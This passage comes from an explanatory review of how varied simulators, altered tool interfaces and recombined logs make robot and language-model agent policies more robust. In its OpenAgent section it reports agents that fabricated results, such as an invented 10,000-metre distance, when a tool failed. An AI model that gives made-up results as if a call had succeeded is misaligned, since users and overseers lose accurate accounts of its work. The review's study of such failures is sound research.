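| All five | 49.7% | 41.0% | 11.5% | 63.1% | 23.8% | 37.8% |

Moving the table by a few centimetres helped more than thousands of textures did. Varying all five factors gave the best result on every task, although the robot still failed in most trials.

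Jin and colleagues call camera position and table height "spatial" factors and the other three "appearance" factors. This division differs from the one between structure and appearance. Changing the table's height is a structural change because it affects where the arm has to go, while moving the camera changes only what the policy sees.

The data for the bell task contain an error. For the three partial combinations, the appendix lists the same trial counts as for the bottle task, and these counts don't match the main results. Leaving out the bell task does not change the order of the averages.

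### Why a few centimetres helped so much

Policies trained with changes to the camera or the table's height did best, even though the real tests changed neither. When the tabletop pattern changed, policies trained with varied table heights succeeded in 24% of trials, compared with 17% for policies trained with varied textures. When irrelevant objects were on the table, policies trained with varied heights succeeded in 15% of trials, compared with 9% for policies trained with irrelevant objects.

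Jin and colleagues think spatial variation strengthens the connection between a policy's visual input and its movements. A policy trained at only one table height can succeed by reaching down the same distance every time. If the height varies, the policy has to use the image to determine how far to reach.

But the benefit could also come from compensating for errors in matching the simulator to the real equipment. Policies trained without variation succeeded in only 12% of real trials even when only the object's position changed. If the simulated table or camera was a centimetre or two out of place, varying its position would have brought the real arrangement into the training range. Wider physics ranges may have helped OpenAI's hand in the same way.

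The two explanations lead to different advice. If the problem was a mismatch between simulated and real positions, a laboratory that measures its camera and table positions precisely could get much of the benefit without varying them, and might then find that textures matter more. Repeating the experiment with corrected simulated positions would help distinguish the explanations. If varied heights still helped as much, Jin and colleagues' explanation would be more convincing.

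The ranking also depends on the range chosen for each factor, since 3 cm of table height and 11,000 textures can't be compared on a common scale. Jin and colleagues didn't vary height and camera together without a third factor, so the results can't show how much the textures added to those two. They also didn't vary the three appearance factors together without other factors.

With at least 260 trials per task and training set, each success rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points or less. But Jin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and the experiment used one robot, one model and one fixed camera. More trials of the same policies wouldn't show how the results would change with another robot or training run.

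### Changing the scene at every step

Jin and colleagues also tried drawing new values for the camera, background and lighting at every simulation step instead of once per episode. They did not do this for table height or irrelevant objects, because a table that jumps during a reach would disrupt the task.

| Varied in training | New values each episode | New values each step |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 20.8% | 26.7% |
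| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |

These are average success rates on the real robot. Resampling at every step was at least as good on every task. Jin and colleagues suggest that constant changes keep the policy from depending on a fixed background and direct its attention to the objects that matter.

A simpler explanation is that the policy sees many more variants. With new values each episode, 100 demonstrations give 100 camera positions. The bell task takes about 85 steps, so new values at each step give about 8,500 positions. Training on thousands of demonstrations with one camera position each would show whether the number of positions matters more than the changes within an episode.

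### Image quality and practice

Varying appearance helped less than varying the camera or table height, but the realism of the images had a large effect. Jin and colleagues trained policies with all five factors varied and images of different quality. Average success on the real robot was 15% with the simplest rendering, 30% with basic ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light, and 38% with more detailed ray tracing.

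Physics seemed to matter less. The researchers trained one set of policies with almost no friction and about one two-hundredth of normal gravity, and they still succeeded in 30% of real trials on average. The policies learn by copying demonstrated movements, many of which may be nearly the same under these conditions. The result provides little evidence about tasks that depend on sliding or throwing, or about policies that learn by trial and error.

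Reinforcement learning, or practice by trial and error, had a large effect even without varied scenes. Jin and colleagues tested this with a slightly different version of the model, which succeeded in 5.6% of real trials after copying demonstrations from an unvaried simulator. Reinforcement learning in the same simulator raised this to 33.4%, and reinforcement learning with varied scenes raised it to 42.8%. The second figure is close to what the original model achieved by copying demonstrations from fully varied scenes. A robot makes mistakes while practising and must recover from them, so it encounters many situations that successful demonstrations leave out.

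### Seven kinds of perturbation

Researchers can test many more changes and models with a simulated benchmark. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for robot arms on which several vision-language-action models succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes these tasks in seven ways: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects.

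OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time on the original tasks and 92.4% with new backgrounds, but its success rate fell to 59.7% when the camera moved and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. π0, an earlier version of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with the camera changes and 6.6% with the new starting poses. The camera changes were much larger than the 1 cm in Jin and colleagues' training. Some moved the camera 15° or more around the scene, and others placed it up to twice as far away.

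A camera on the robot's wrist made a large difference when the main camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a wrist camera, and a version without it succeeded only 16.8% of the time. Jin and colleagues' policies had no wrist camera, so camera variation may have helped them more than it would help robots with one.

Fei and colleagues also found that changes compound, with two perturbations together lowering success more than their separate effects would predict. Jin and colleagues had changed one factor at a time in their real tests, partly because an earlier study of robot manipulation found that most pairs of changes do not compound. If Fei and colleagues' result also holds on real robots, tests of single changes will overestimate success in a room where the lighting, table and objects all differ.

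### An ignored instruction

Some of the models barely used their instructions, even though they seemed to cope well with reworded ones. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero. The robot usually picked up the object it had picked up in training, for example taking the alphabet soup when told to fetch the butter.

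This is goal misgeneralization, like the mouse that runs to the corner. Each training scene always came with the same target, so a policy could succeed either by following the instruction or by doing what the scene called for. Changing the wallpaper or camera angle can't separate these goals. Training needs examples of the same scene with different instructions, which SimFoundry's task cousins could provide.

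### Training on the perturbations

Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated runs with perturbations. The test used different perturbation values, such as other textures and camera angles that differed by 5°, so it mostly measured interpolation.

| Perturbation in the test | Included in the new training data? | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
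| Camera | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Starting pose | No | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Instruction | Yes | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | Yes | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | Yes | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | Extra objects only | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All tests | | 67.9% | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the camera tests, where the model had the most room to improve among the perturbations it trained on. It still did poorly on new starting poses, which the training data did not include.

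This gap is explained by how Fei and colleagues made the data. They replayed the recorded actions from the original demonstrations in each altered scene and kept the runs that succeeded. Replay works when the camera moves or the wallpaper changes, because the arm can make the same movements. If the arm starts somewhere else or the target object moves, the old movements miss the object. Those variants need new demonstrations, just as an added wall needs a recording of a detour. Scripted skills, splicing and reinforcement learning can produce new movements, but they take more work than replay.

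### Scores in late 2026

Recent models score higher on LIBERO-Plus than earlier ones, even without training on its perturbations. In *DIVA* (October 2026), Feng, Sun and colleagues added a component to OpenVLA-OFT that estimates how relevant each part of the image is to the instruction and weakens the less relevant parts. They reported that this raised the model's overall score from 69.6% to 72.6%.

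*One View, One Action* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) made a larger improvement by changing what the model has to predict. A robot's action is usually a movement in the robot's own coordinates, so the model has to learn how these relate to each camera's view. If it learns this for only one camera position, it may fail when the camera moves. The paper's model, OVOA-VLA, also learns to predict each movement as it appears from each camera. A movement to the robot's left, for example, might be away from one camera and to the right as seen from another. A designer who knows the cameras' positions can calculate these extra targets from the original demonstrations.

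| Model | Trained on perturbed scenes? | Camera | Starting pose | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, jointly trained version (2025) | No | 55.6% | 21.7% | 67.9% |
| The same, with perturbed training data (2025) | Yes | 92.8% | 30.3% | 79.5% |
| π0.5, retested in November 2026 | No | 66.2% | 67.2% | 77.4% |
| OVOA-VLA (November 2026) | No | 75.4% | 88.4% | 88.1% |

OVOA-VLA now scores higher overall than the older model trained on the perturbations. But that older model still does best when the camera moves, so training on a particular change the robot will face can help more than using a generally better model.

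The overall scores should be read with some caution. Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of the models available in 2025 could solve, which probably lowered those models' scores relative to those of later models. OVOA-VLA also builds on π0.5, which had already been trained on a lot of other robot data. Liu and colleagues did not train OVOA-VLA on the perturbed scenes, so it is unclear how much combining the two methods would help.

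OVOA-VLA also did better on a real arm. Liu and colleagues trained it and π0.5 on demonstrations recorded with a fixed main camera, then ran tests with that camera moved or the arm starting in a different pose. In 60 trials per model, a faster version of OVOA-VLA succeeded 58.3% of the time, compared with 28.3% for π0.5.

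## Altered tools and interfaces for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by writing requests to other programs, called tools, and reading the replies. They can fail after a change that requires no new skill. If a developer renames a tool, for example, the agent only has to write the new name, whereas a robot arm has to move differently when a table is higher than it was in training. Yet some trained agents keep writing the old name until they run out of turns.

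### What a training sandbox contains

A sandbox is a simulator for a language-model agent. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who introduced a test setting called OpenAgent, built a sandbox with 12 tools from a database of places in Beijing. One tool takes a phone number and returns the name of a place, and another takes a name and returns coordinates. To find the coordinates that go with a phone number, the agent has to call the first tool, read the name, and pass it to the second. Random strings replace the real names and numbers, so the model can't answer from memory.

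The structural features of a sandbox are:

- the name, description and parameters of each tool
- the set of tools on offer
- what happens when a tool fails, such as an error message or an empty reply
- the form of the replies, such as structured data or a plain sentence

The user's question differs from task to task, so it is part of the starting state. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) groups changes by whether they affect observations, actions, rewards or transitions. It also applies domain randomization, a method from robotics, to tool use.

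*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks who founded Buddhism and where it began.

| Version | Tools on offer | Correct request |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `get_core_beliefs`, `get_origin` | `get_origin`, "Buddhism" |
| Renamed | `function_01`, `function_02` | `function_02`, "Buddhism" |
| Renamed, with a distractor | `function_01`, `function_02` ($0.01 a call), `function_03` ($0.21 a call) | `function_02`, "Buddhism" |

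The question, the original tools' descriptions and replies, and the argument "Buddhism" stay the same in all three versions. An agent that reads the descriptions can handle the second version as easily as the first. In the third, the descriptions of `function_02` and `function_03` differ only in price, so the agent also has to compare prices.

### Meanings or strings

Many developers train agents on trajectories, recordings of a stronger model completing tasks. An agent can learn to copy these recordings well by learning what each action does or by learning which word usually comes next. Both methods give the same score as long as the words stay the same.

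To separate the two, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the actions in 16 environments from two benchmarks. One version used synonyms and another used meaningless symbols, and both of these kept a description of every action. The table shows scores on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Agent | Trained on trajectories? | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
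|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM, medium | Yes | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM, large | Yes | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

The trained agents lost nearly all of their performance when "click" became "press". One agent kept writing "click" although the environment had listed only "find" and "press" as valid. Untrained agents almost never used the old names. Replacing the names with synonyms is a fairer test than replacing them with symbols, because GPT-5-mini also failed with symbols, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to training.

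WebShop is an extreme case. In most environments the drops were smaller, and some trained agents kept most of what they had learned. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on trajectories from another benchmark's version of WebShop, the model's score rose from 10 to 89 and stayed above 80 after renaming.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46 to 51 with the original names. But in two versions with new names, training lowered the score from 47 and 52 to about 37.

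Gu and colleagues also measured how strongly agents prefer the old names when they have a choice. They offered each action under two names, the original and a synonym, and computed

IR = exp( average over tasks of log( (n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1) ) )

where n_old and n_new count how often the agent used each name in a task. An agent with no preference gets about 1, and one that uses the old name nine times in every task and never uses the new one gets 10. In ALFWorld, the medium AgentLM scored 15.5, while two untrained models scored 0.96 and 1.23. But in WebShop, where renaming ruined its performance, it scored 1.00. An agent may show no preference between two names and still be unable to manage without the old one, so this measure can't replace the renaming test.

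### Copying demonstrations and practising for reward

Lv and colleagues tested a wider range of changes and compared two ways of training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to copy correct demonstrations. The other was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each task several times and training reinforces the attempts that do better than their average. GRPO resembles PPO but uses this average in place of a value network.

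The table gives the accuracy of the fully trained agents. Where the researchers altered three tools one at a time, it gives the average.

| Change in the test | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Tool has a synonym for a name | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Tool has a random string for a name | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Familiar name now belongs to a tool with another use | 49.8% | 68.7% |
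| Replies come as plain text | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| Tool returns an empty reply | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Error message names a replacement tool | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Irrelevant text surrounds the question | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Tools depend on each other in reverse order | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Whole task moves to medical registration | 59.2% | 87.8% |

Reinforcement learning gave better results than supervised training on demonstrations for most changes to the tools, and its advantage was largest when an error message included the fix. Every call in the demonstrations succeeded, so the supervised agent had no examples of responding to a failed call. In one case, a tool returned a message that a setting must now be 3. The supervised agent mentioned the message but then ran an unrelated lookup, while the agent trained with reinforcement learning changed the setting and tried again.

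This advantage did not extend to the wording of questions. Irrelevant text lowered the reinforcement-trained agent's score by 30 points and the supervised agent's by only 7. The results don't support a general ranking of the two methods, although Lv and colleagues emphasize the weaknesses of supervised training.

Neither agent reliably refused impossible tasks. When the distance tool failed and no other tool could replace it, the supervised agent invented an answer as if the call had worked. The reinforcement-trained agent sometimes noted the failure and then made up a distance of 10,000 metres. Every training task had a solution and the reward depended mostly on the right answer, so training gave the agent no reason to refuse.

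The researchers later replaced the simulated distance tool with a real mapping service and retrained both agents. The same patterns appeared, which suggests that they aren't specific to the simulation.

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that robustness tests usually change how tools look rather than how a job is divided among them. OpenAgent includes a small test that changes the division, in which a new tool does the work of two old ones. The supervised and reinforcement-trained agents both stayed nearly as accurate as before. The supervised agent used the new tool for about 1% of its calls and the reinforcement-trained one for 4% to 15%, depending on the tool. But the old tools still worked, so neither agent had to adapt.

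### Adding altered runs to the demonstrations

To make supervised agents more robust, Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of the demonstrations with altered ones. Some contained an unexpected reply followed by a correction, others a fatal error followed by a refusal, and others had renamed tools and reworded descriptions. The table compares agents after 800 training steps. The middle columns give the change in accuracy relative to unaltered tasks, so −50% means the agent gave half as many correct answers.

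| Altered demonstrations | Familiar name, another use | Error names a replacement | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4% | −45.3% | 0.2% |
| Unexpected replies | −30.1% | −3.2% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors | −38.9% | −36.5% | 99.2% |
| New names and descriptions | −14.9% | −34.2% | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1% | −5.3% | 99.6% |

Each type of alteration mostly helped agents with the corresponding problem. Practicing error recovery did almost nothing to teach them refusal, and practicing refusal did little to improve recovery. Similarly, training robot arms on new camera positions helped much less when the arm started in a new pose.

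The agent's gains on replacement tools and impossible tasks therefore came on kinds of change it had practised, although the exact messages differed. The first test, which gave an existing tool name a new use, was closer to an unseen kind of change, because the agent had trained on tools that were renamed but worked as before. Training on renamed tools helped there too, probably because both situations require reading the tool's description.

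In a further test, which the paper describes as reversing the order in which tools depend on each other, the loss fell from 28.0% to 9.8%. But the paper's detailed results list a loss of about 52% for reversed tools and 28.0% for the move to medical registration, so it is unclear which change this test measured.

Lv and colleagues don't report how the new agents did on unaltered tasks, so we don't know whether the training made them worse at those tasks. The agents refused often, but their small losses on the solvable tests suggest that they rarely refused tasks they could solve.

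### Noise in some of the practice attempts

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added disturbances to reinforcement learning. With their method, NoisyAgent, the simulated user may be vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and tool results may be missing, cut short, wrong or padded with irrelevant details.

Training starts without noise. As the agent improves, the algorithm adds noise to a growing share of the attempts at each task, up to half. It makes the noise harder and more frequent only when the success rate with noise is within 5 percentage points of the rate without it. OpenAI's algorithm similarly widened its physics ranges only after the robot hand succeeded.

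NoisyAgent scores noisy and clean attempts separately. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of clean attempts and 20% of noisy ones. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the groups were combined, every success would get an advantage of 1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, a noisy success gets 2 and a noisy failure only −0.5, so training strongly reinforces rare successes and only lightly penalizes failures when most attempts fail.

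The table gives average success rates across six areas, including airline bookings, retail and food delivery. Ordinary training here means GSPO, the reinforcement-learning method that NoisyAgent builds on.

| Model | Training | Noisy tasks | Unaltered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | With noise | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 21.5% | 28.7% |
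| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | With noise | 32.1% | 37.7% |

Training with noise added 4 to 5 points on noisy tasks and did not lower success on unaltered ones. The small gains on unaltered tasks could be due to chance, since the researchers repeated the tests four times but report no repeated training runs. The agents also became wordier. On unaltered retail tasks, the smaller model wrote about twice as much as after ordinary training, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

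An agent's success depends heavily on how much noise it meets in training. In food delivery, the smaller model succeeded in 21.5% of noisy tasks after the full method and 16.0% after training without noise. When every training attempt was noisy, it succeeded in only 13.3%, barely better than the untrained model's 11.8%. Its success on unaltered tasks was also lower, at 14.8% compared with 22.3% after the full method. The CausalWorld agents had a similar problem when every physical property varied from the start.

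These gains are mostly on kinds of change the agents saw in training. The training and test tasks came from the same two benchmarks, and the noise in both consisted of difficult users and faulty tools. The experiment doesn't show whether practice with faulty tools would help an agent handle renamed tools.

### Comparing the agent's choices across interfaces

Training on many interfaces rewards an agent for succeeding in each one, but not for making the same choice in all of them. The agent can still learn a shortcut that works in every training interface, much as a mouse can learn to run to the corner when the cheese is always there. Tajdini and colleagues therefore added a penalty for making different choices in different interfaces.

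CIPR first gives every tool a neutral name, such as `function_01`. It then makes an altered version of each interface by adding a worse copy of every tool (for example, one described as deprecated or slower), renumbering all the tools, and shuffling their order. Because a program makes these changes, it can match each original tool to its counterpart in the altered interface.

The penalty compares the agent's probabilities of choosing each tool in the two interfaces:

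D = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over all tools a and the option of calling none

Here q is the probability in the plain interface and p is the probability in the altered one. Suppose that in the plain interface the agent chooses the right tool with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. D is about 0.31 if these become 0.6 and 0.4 in the altered one, and 0 if they stay the same.

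A worse copy has no counterpart in the plain interface, so the program sets its q to 10⁻¹². If a tenth of the probability moves to such a copy, D rises to about 2.4. The penalty therefore also trains the agent to avoid the worse copies. The agent still has to learn which of the original tools is right from the ordinary reward, because making the same mistake in both interfaces incurs no penalty.

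One part of the penalty compares the agent's choices at each step of a single response with its choices when the tool names are replaced throughout. The other part compares averages over responses that the agent writes separately in each interface, since a different set of tools may call for different reasoning.

### Changes missing from training

Tajdini and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning, training on several interfaces, and training on several interfaces with the consistency penalty. They tested the agents on 2,501 single requests. Some tests added typing errors or distractor tools. Others included two versions of the right tool. The version that cost more or ran slower kept the familiar name, and the better one got a new name. In half of these tests, the user asked for a cheap or fast tool, and in the other half, the user only asked the agent to describe the tools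 first.

| Model | Training | Unaltered | Worse copies, as in training | Typos and distractors | Better tool, requested | Better tool, not requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 73.3% | | 71.6% | 29.3% | 20.9% |
| | Ordinary, neutral names in test | 70.7% | 49.1% | 68.9% | 46.0% | 33.5% |
| | Several interfaces | 74.0% | 68.2% | 71.5% | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| | With consistency | 74.9% | 68.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 42.3% |
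| Qwen3.5-4B | Ordinary | 84.8% | | 84.2% | 84.8% | 60.2% |
| | Ordinary, neutral names in test | 84.6% | 77.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 52.3% |
| | Several interfaces | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 70.7% |
| | With consistency | 85.0% | 83.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 73.0% |

The last two rows for each model also use neutral names in the test. A program between the agent and the tools replaces the real names with neutral ones and translates the agent's requests back.

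When the worse copies of tools resembled those in training, training with several interfaces raised accuracy by 19 points for the smaller model and 8 for the larger one, compared with ordinary training and neutral names. Adding consistency brought no clear further gain there. It helped more when the better tool had a new name, adding 2 to 3 points for the smaller model. For the larger model, it added 2.3 points when the user stated no preference but only 0.4 when the user asked for the better tool. The 95% confidence intervals extend up to 2 points either way and don't account for differences between training runs. Because each method was trained only once, the benefit of consistency is plausible but uncertain.

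Replacing the names with neutral ones during the test gave the smaller model its largest gain, raising the ordinary agent's accuracy from 29.3% to 46.0% when the user asked for a better tool. Training on several interfaces added 5.5 points, and consistency added another 2.1. When the user stated no preference, however, neutral names lowered the larger ordinary agent's accuracy by 8 points.

How much these tests differ from training is also debatable. Tajdini and colleagues write that training never rewarded a preference for cheaper or faster tools. But some of the worse copies in training were described as slower, and choosing one counted as a mistake. Tests with faster tools may therefore be closer to training than tests with cheaper ones. With no stated preference, consistency raised the smaller model's accuracy by 4.7 points for faster tools and only 0.7 for cheaper ones, which fits this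 explanation. The larger model, however, gained more for cheaper tools (2.7 points) than for faster ones (1.8).

### Shortcuts that the variants teach

A badly chosen variant can replace one shortcut with another. In one version of the experiment, each training interface had a single added tool and no shuffling, and the agent learned to rely on position instead of names. It chose correctly in 70.8% of tests when the better tool came first in the list, but in only 16.5% when the costlier one did. The full method, which used copies of every tool and a shuffled order, reduced the agent's reliance on position but didn't remove it, with 60.5% and 46.9% correct.

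Tajdini and colleagues also tested the smallest AgentLM, whose WebShop score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when "search" and "click" were renamed "find" and "press". Hiding the names raised the score to 75.7 without retraining, and retraining with one part of the consistency penalty raised it to 81.0. The retrained agent scored 76.0 even when it saw the synonyms directly. But when "search" and "click" swapped meanings, both the original and the retrained agent scored zero. A developer who controls how the agent connects to its tools can therefore avoid much of the problem by hiding the names. Retraining matters more if the agent has to read the names directly.

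### Costs in longer tasks

Training on several interfaces did not lower accuracy on unaltered single requests, with or without the consistency penalty, but it may have lowered scores in longer conversations with simulated customers. On unaltered retail tasks, Qwen3.5-4B scored 66.7 after ordinary training, 58.1 after training on several interfaces and 57.3 when the consistency penalty was added. On airline tasks, the scores were 76, 74 and 68. The confidence intervals extend 4 to 14 points either way, so these differences may be due to chance, but it is also possible that the training lowered scores substantially.

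The score of the agent with consistency fell least when the tools changed, mostly because it started lower. The ordinary agent still scored higher under every group of changes in both areas.

Adding the consistency penalty also lowered accuracy in a test with misspelled, random or shuffled tool and parameter names. When the alterations started from neutral names, Qwen3.5-4B got 49.0% of the altered requests right after training on several interfaces alone and 39.7% with the penalty added. The penalty compares only which tool the agent chooses, not the arguments it enters, so it doesn't directly protect against changes to parameters.

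## Learned simulators and recombined logs, when no exact simulator exists

A designer can move a wall or rename a tool in a simulator because a program defines both. Nobody has an exact program for a busy road junction or a towel that a robot is folding, so these settings lack the faithful, editable simulator that Boustati and colleagues required. A physics engine can stand in for some scenes, such as a kitchen with rigid cabinets, but for many settings, only a log of past behaviour is available. A designer can recombine parts of the log into new experience, or train a world model on it and edit the model's predictions.

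### Swapping objects between recordings

Suppose a camera records two pucks sliding on a table. In one time step, the red puck moves from 10 to 12 cm while the blue one rests at 80 cm. In a step from another day, the red puck moves from 30 to 25 cm and the blue one from 60 to 63 cm. The pucks don't touch in either step, so neither affects the other's motion. We can therefore combine the red puck's motion from the first step with the blue puck's motion from the second. This gives an unrecorded step that still obeys the table's physics.

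*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) turned this idea into an algorithm called CoDA. It relies on a "mask" that lists the objects and actions that influence each object at a given moment.

1. Pick two recorded steps and use the mask to find groups of objects that don't influence each other. If a robot is pushing the red puck, its action belongs to the red puck's group.
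2. Swap one group between the two steps.
3. Apply the mask to the new arrangement, and discard it if the groups would now interact.

The last check catches impossible combinations. If the blue puck had been at 11 cm in the second step, the swap would have put it in the red puck's path, and the red puck's recorded movement would have passed through it.

Recombining n recorded steps with m independent groups can yield up to n^m steps, so a thousand recorded steps with two pucks can yield a million. The designer also needs a way to calculate the reward for each new step.

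Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a version of Pong in which the agent learned offline. The table gives average success over ten training runs. In the last two columns, the agent trained on one generated step for every real one. The "learned model" was a set of seven networks that predicted new steps.

| Real steps in the log | Log only | With a learned model | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 43.8% |
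| 50,000 | 22.8% | 36.6% | 66.6% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 77.8% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 85.0% |

CoDA helped about as much as doubling the log. The agent had to learn the mask from the same data, but this seems to be easier than learning to predict movement. In a game of bouncing shapes, Pitis and colleagues trained one network to do both. Using its mask to swap objects sped up learning, while training the agent on its predictions worked badly. A crude mask was enough in two simulated tasks with a robot arm, where treating objects more than 10 cm apart as independent roughly halved the experience the agent needed.

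### When the objects are not independent

Contact is the obvious case. At the opening break in billiards, the balls are packed together and there is nothing to swap.

A shared condition is harder to notice. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. Within either room, the floor is the same at every step, so it looks irrelevant to how things move. A swap between the rooms could then pair a puck that slid on ice with a description of the dry room. CoDA needs both recordings to follow the same physical rules, so it can only rearrange objects under the physics already in the log and can't create a variant with new friction.

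The method also assumes that random disturbances affect each object separately. If someone bumps the table, both pucks jump at once, and a swap would pair a jolted puck with an undisturbed one.

Even valid swaps change the mix of training data, because CoDA adds only steps without contact between the swapped groups. If a fifth of the real steps involve a collision and the designer adds three swapped steps for each real one, collisions fall to 5% of the data. In Pong, five swapped steps per real one worked slightly worse than three, which Pitis and colleagues attribute to this kind of shift.

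### Two boxes and one hook

Swapping also fails when two objects never touch but the same tool moves both. In *MoCoDA*, Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated robot that sweeps two boxes across a table with a long hook. The hook influences both boxes, so all three can form a single group.

MoCoDA handles this with a learned model whose structure follows the mask. When only the hook touches the boxes, the model predicts each box's movement from that box and the hook, ignoring the other box. The algorithm then generates arrangements in which each pairing of a box with the hook resembles one in the data, even if all three objects never appeared that way together. The model predicts what happens next, and an agent trains on the predictions.

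Learning about each box separately takes much less data than learning about whole arrangements. If each box can be in 100 places, there are 10,000 arrangements of the two boxes but only 100 places to learn about for each box. A policy doesn't get this benefit directly. Two billiard balls that are far apart now may collide later, so a good plan has to consider them together. MoCoDA therefore trains the policy on generated arrangements.

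In the log, the robot always swept exactly one box to a side of the table. The test required both boxes on the same side, which the agent had never seen. The results table gives average success over three training runs with two offline learning algorithms.

| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| MoCoDA | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| MoCoDA, box positions spread evenly | 64.7% | 84.0% |
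| The same, from a model that ignores the mask | 15.3% | 26.0% |

The best version used outside knowledge. The researchers supplied the mask, and they spread the boxes evenly across the table because they knew the task depended on box positions. Two other learning algorithms failed with every dataset.

A simpler experiment, in which an agent moved around a square, shows why accuracy on the log is a poor way to choose a model. A model that did not use the mask had a slightly lower error on the log than one that did, but almost three times the error on MoCoDA's new combinations.

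### Replaying an episode with other actions

Unlike CoDA and MoCoDA, which build new situations, counterfactually guided policy search takes a situation that occurred and tries different actions in it. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) followed Pearl's method. They inferred the random events behind a logged episode, then ran another policy under the same events.

They tested this in a version of Sokoban where each tile looked empty 90% of the time. The main unknown was the starting layout. A network that generated layouts from scratch often produced impossible ones, which gave misleading estimates of how well a policy would do in the real game. When the network inferred each layout from a complete 50-step episode, the estimates became accurate. Policies trained on inferred layouts also did better than those trained on layouts generated from scratch.

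Buesing and colleagues gave the method the true rules for how boxes move, and they trained the network that inferred layouts with access to the hidden layouts. A real log would not contain the rules or the hidden layouts. They also warn that bad inference can make the alternatives look too good. If the method attributes a failure to the agent's move when the layout made failure inevitable, it will overestimate every other move.

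A designer could use the same recipe to make a structural change, such as adding a wall to an inferred layout before replaying it, but the Sokoban experiments changed only the policy.

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues showed how to predict the outcome of a different action without a game's true rules. They trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into images, to predict the next frame of Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur avoids cacti and birds. To find out what would have happened if the dinosaur had jumped, they ran the model backwards to recover the noise behind a recorded frame, then forwards from that noise with the new action. The resulting frame keeps the same cactus but changes the dinosaur.

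They also prove that such edits can be exact even if the model is wrong about how often each random event occurs, because the recording supplies the event. In the game, the edited frames had about a quarter of the ordinary model's pixel error on obstacles.

Kim and colleagues then used the predictions to judge actions during training. Over fifteen runs, the resulting policies hit an average of 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for policies trained with the ordinary world model. Results varied much more between runs with the ordinary model, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the gap. The method looks more reliable, but the evidence that it produces a better typical policy is weak. Training and testing used the same game, so the results don't show how the policies would handle changed conditions.

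### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, already uses a learned simulator that engineers can edit. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which adapts Google DeepMind's general world model, Genie 3, to driving. It generates what the car's cameras and its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) would detect. Engineers can control it in three ways:

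- Driving inputs send the car along a different route from the one in a recording, or make it go ahead where it originally yielded.
- Scene layouts change the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- Written instructions change the weather or time of day, or create a whole scene.

Waymo's examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. Its cars may never have recorded anything similar, but Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo also says the model stays realistic on new routes, where methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down because parts of the view are missing.

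The announcement gives no measured effect on the driving policy. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations, and no later measurement seems to be public. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) cites safety data for the driving system as a whole, which doesn't show how much the world model contributed. A useful experiment would train two driving policies that differ only in whether they trained on edited scenes, then compare them on real situations that neither had trained on.

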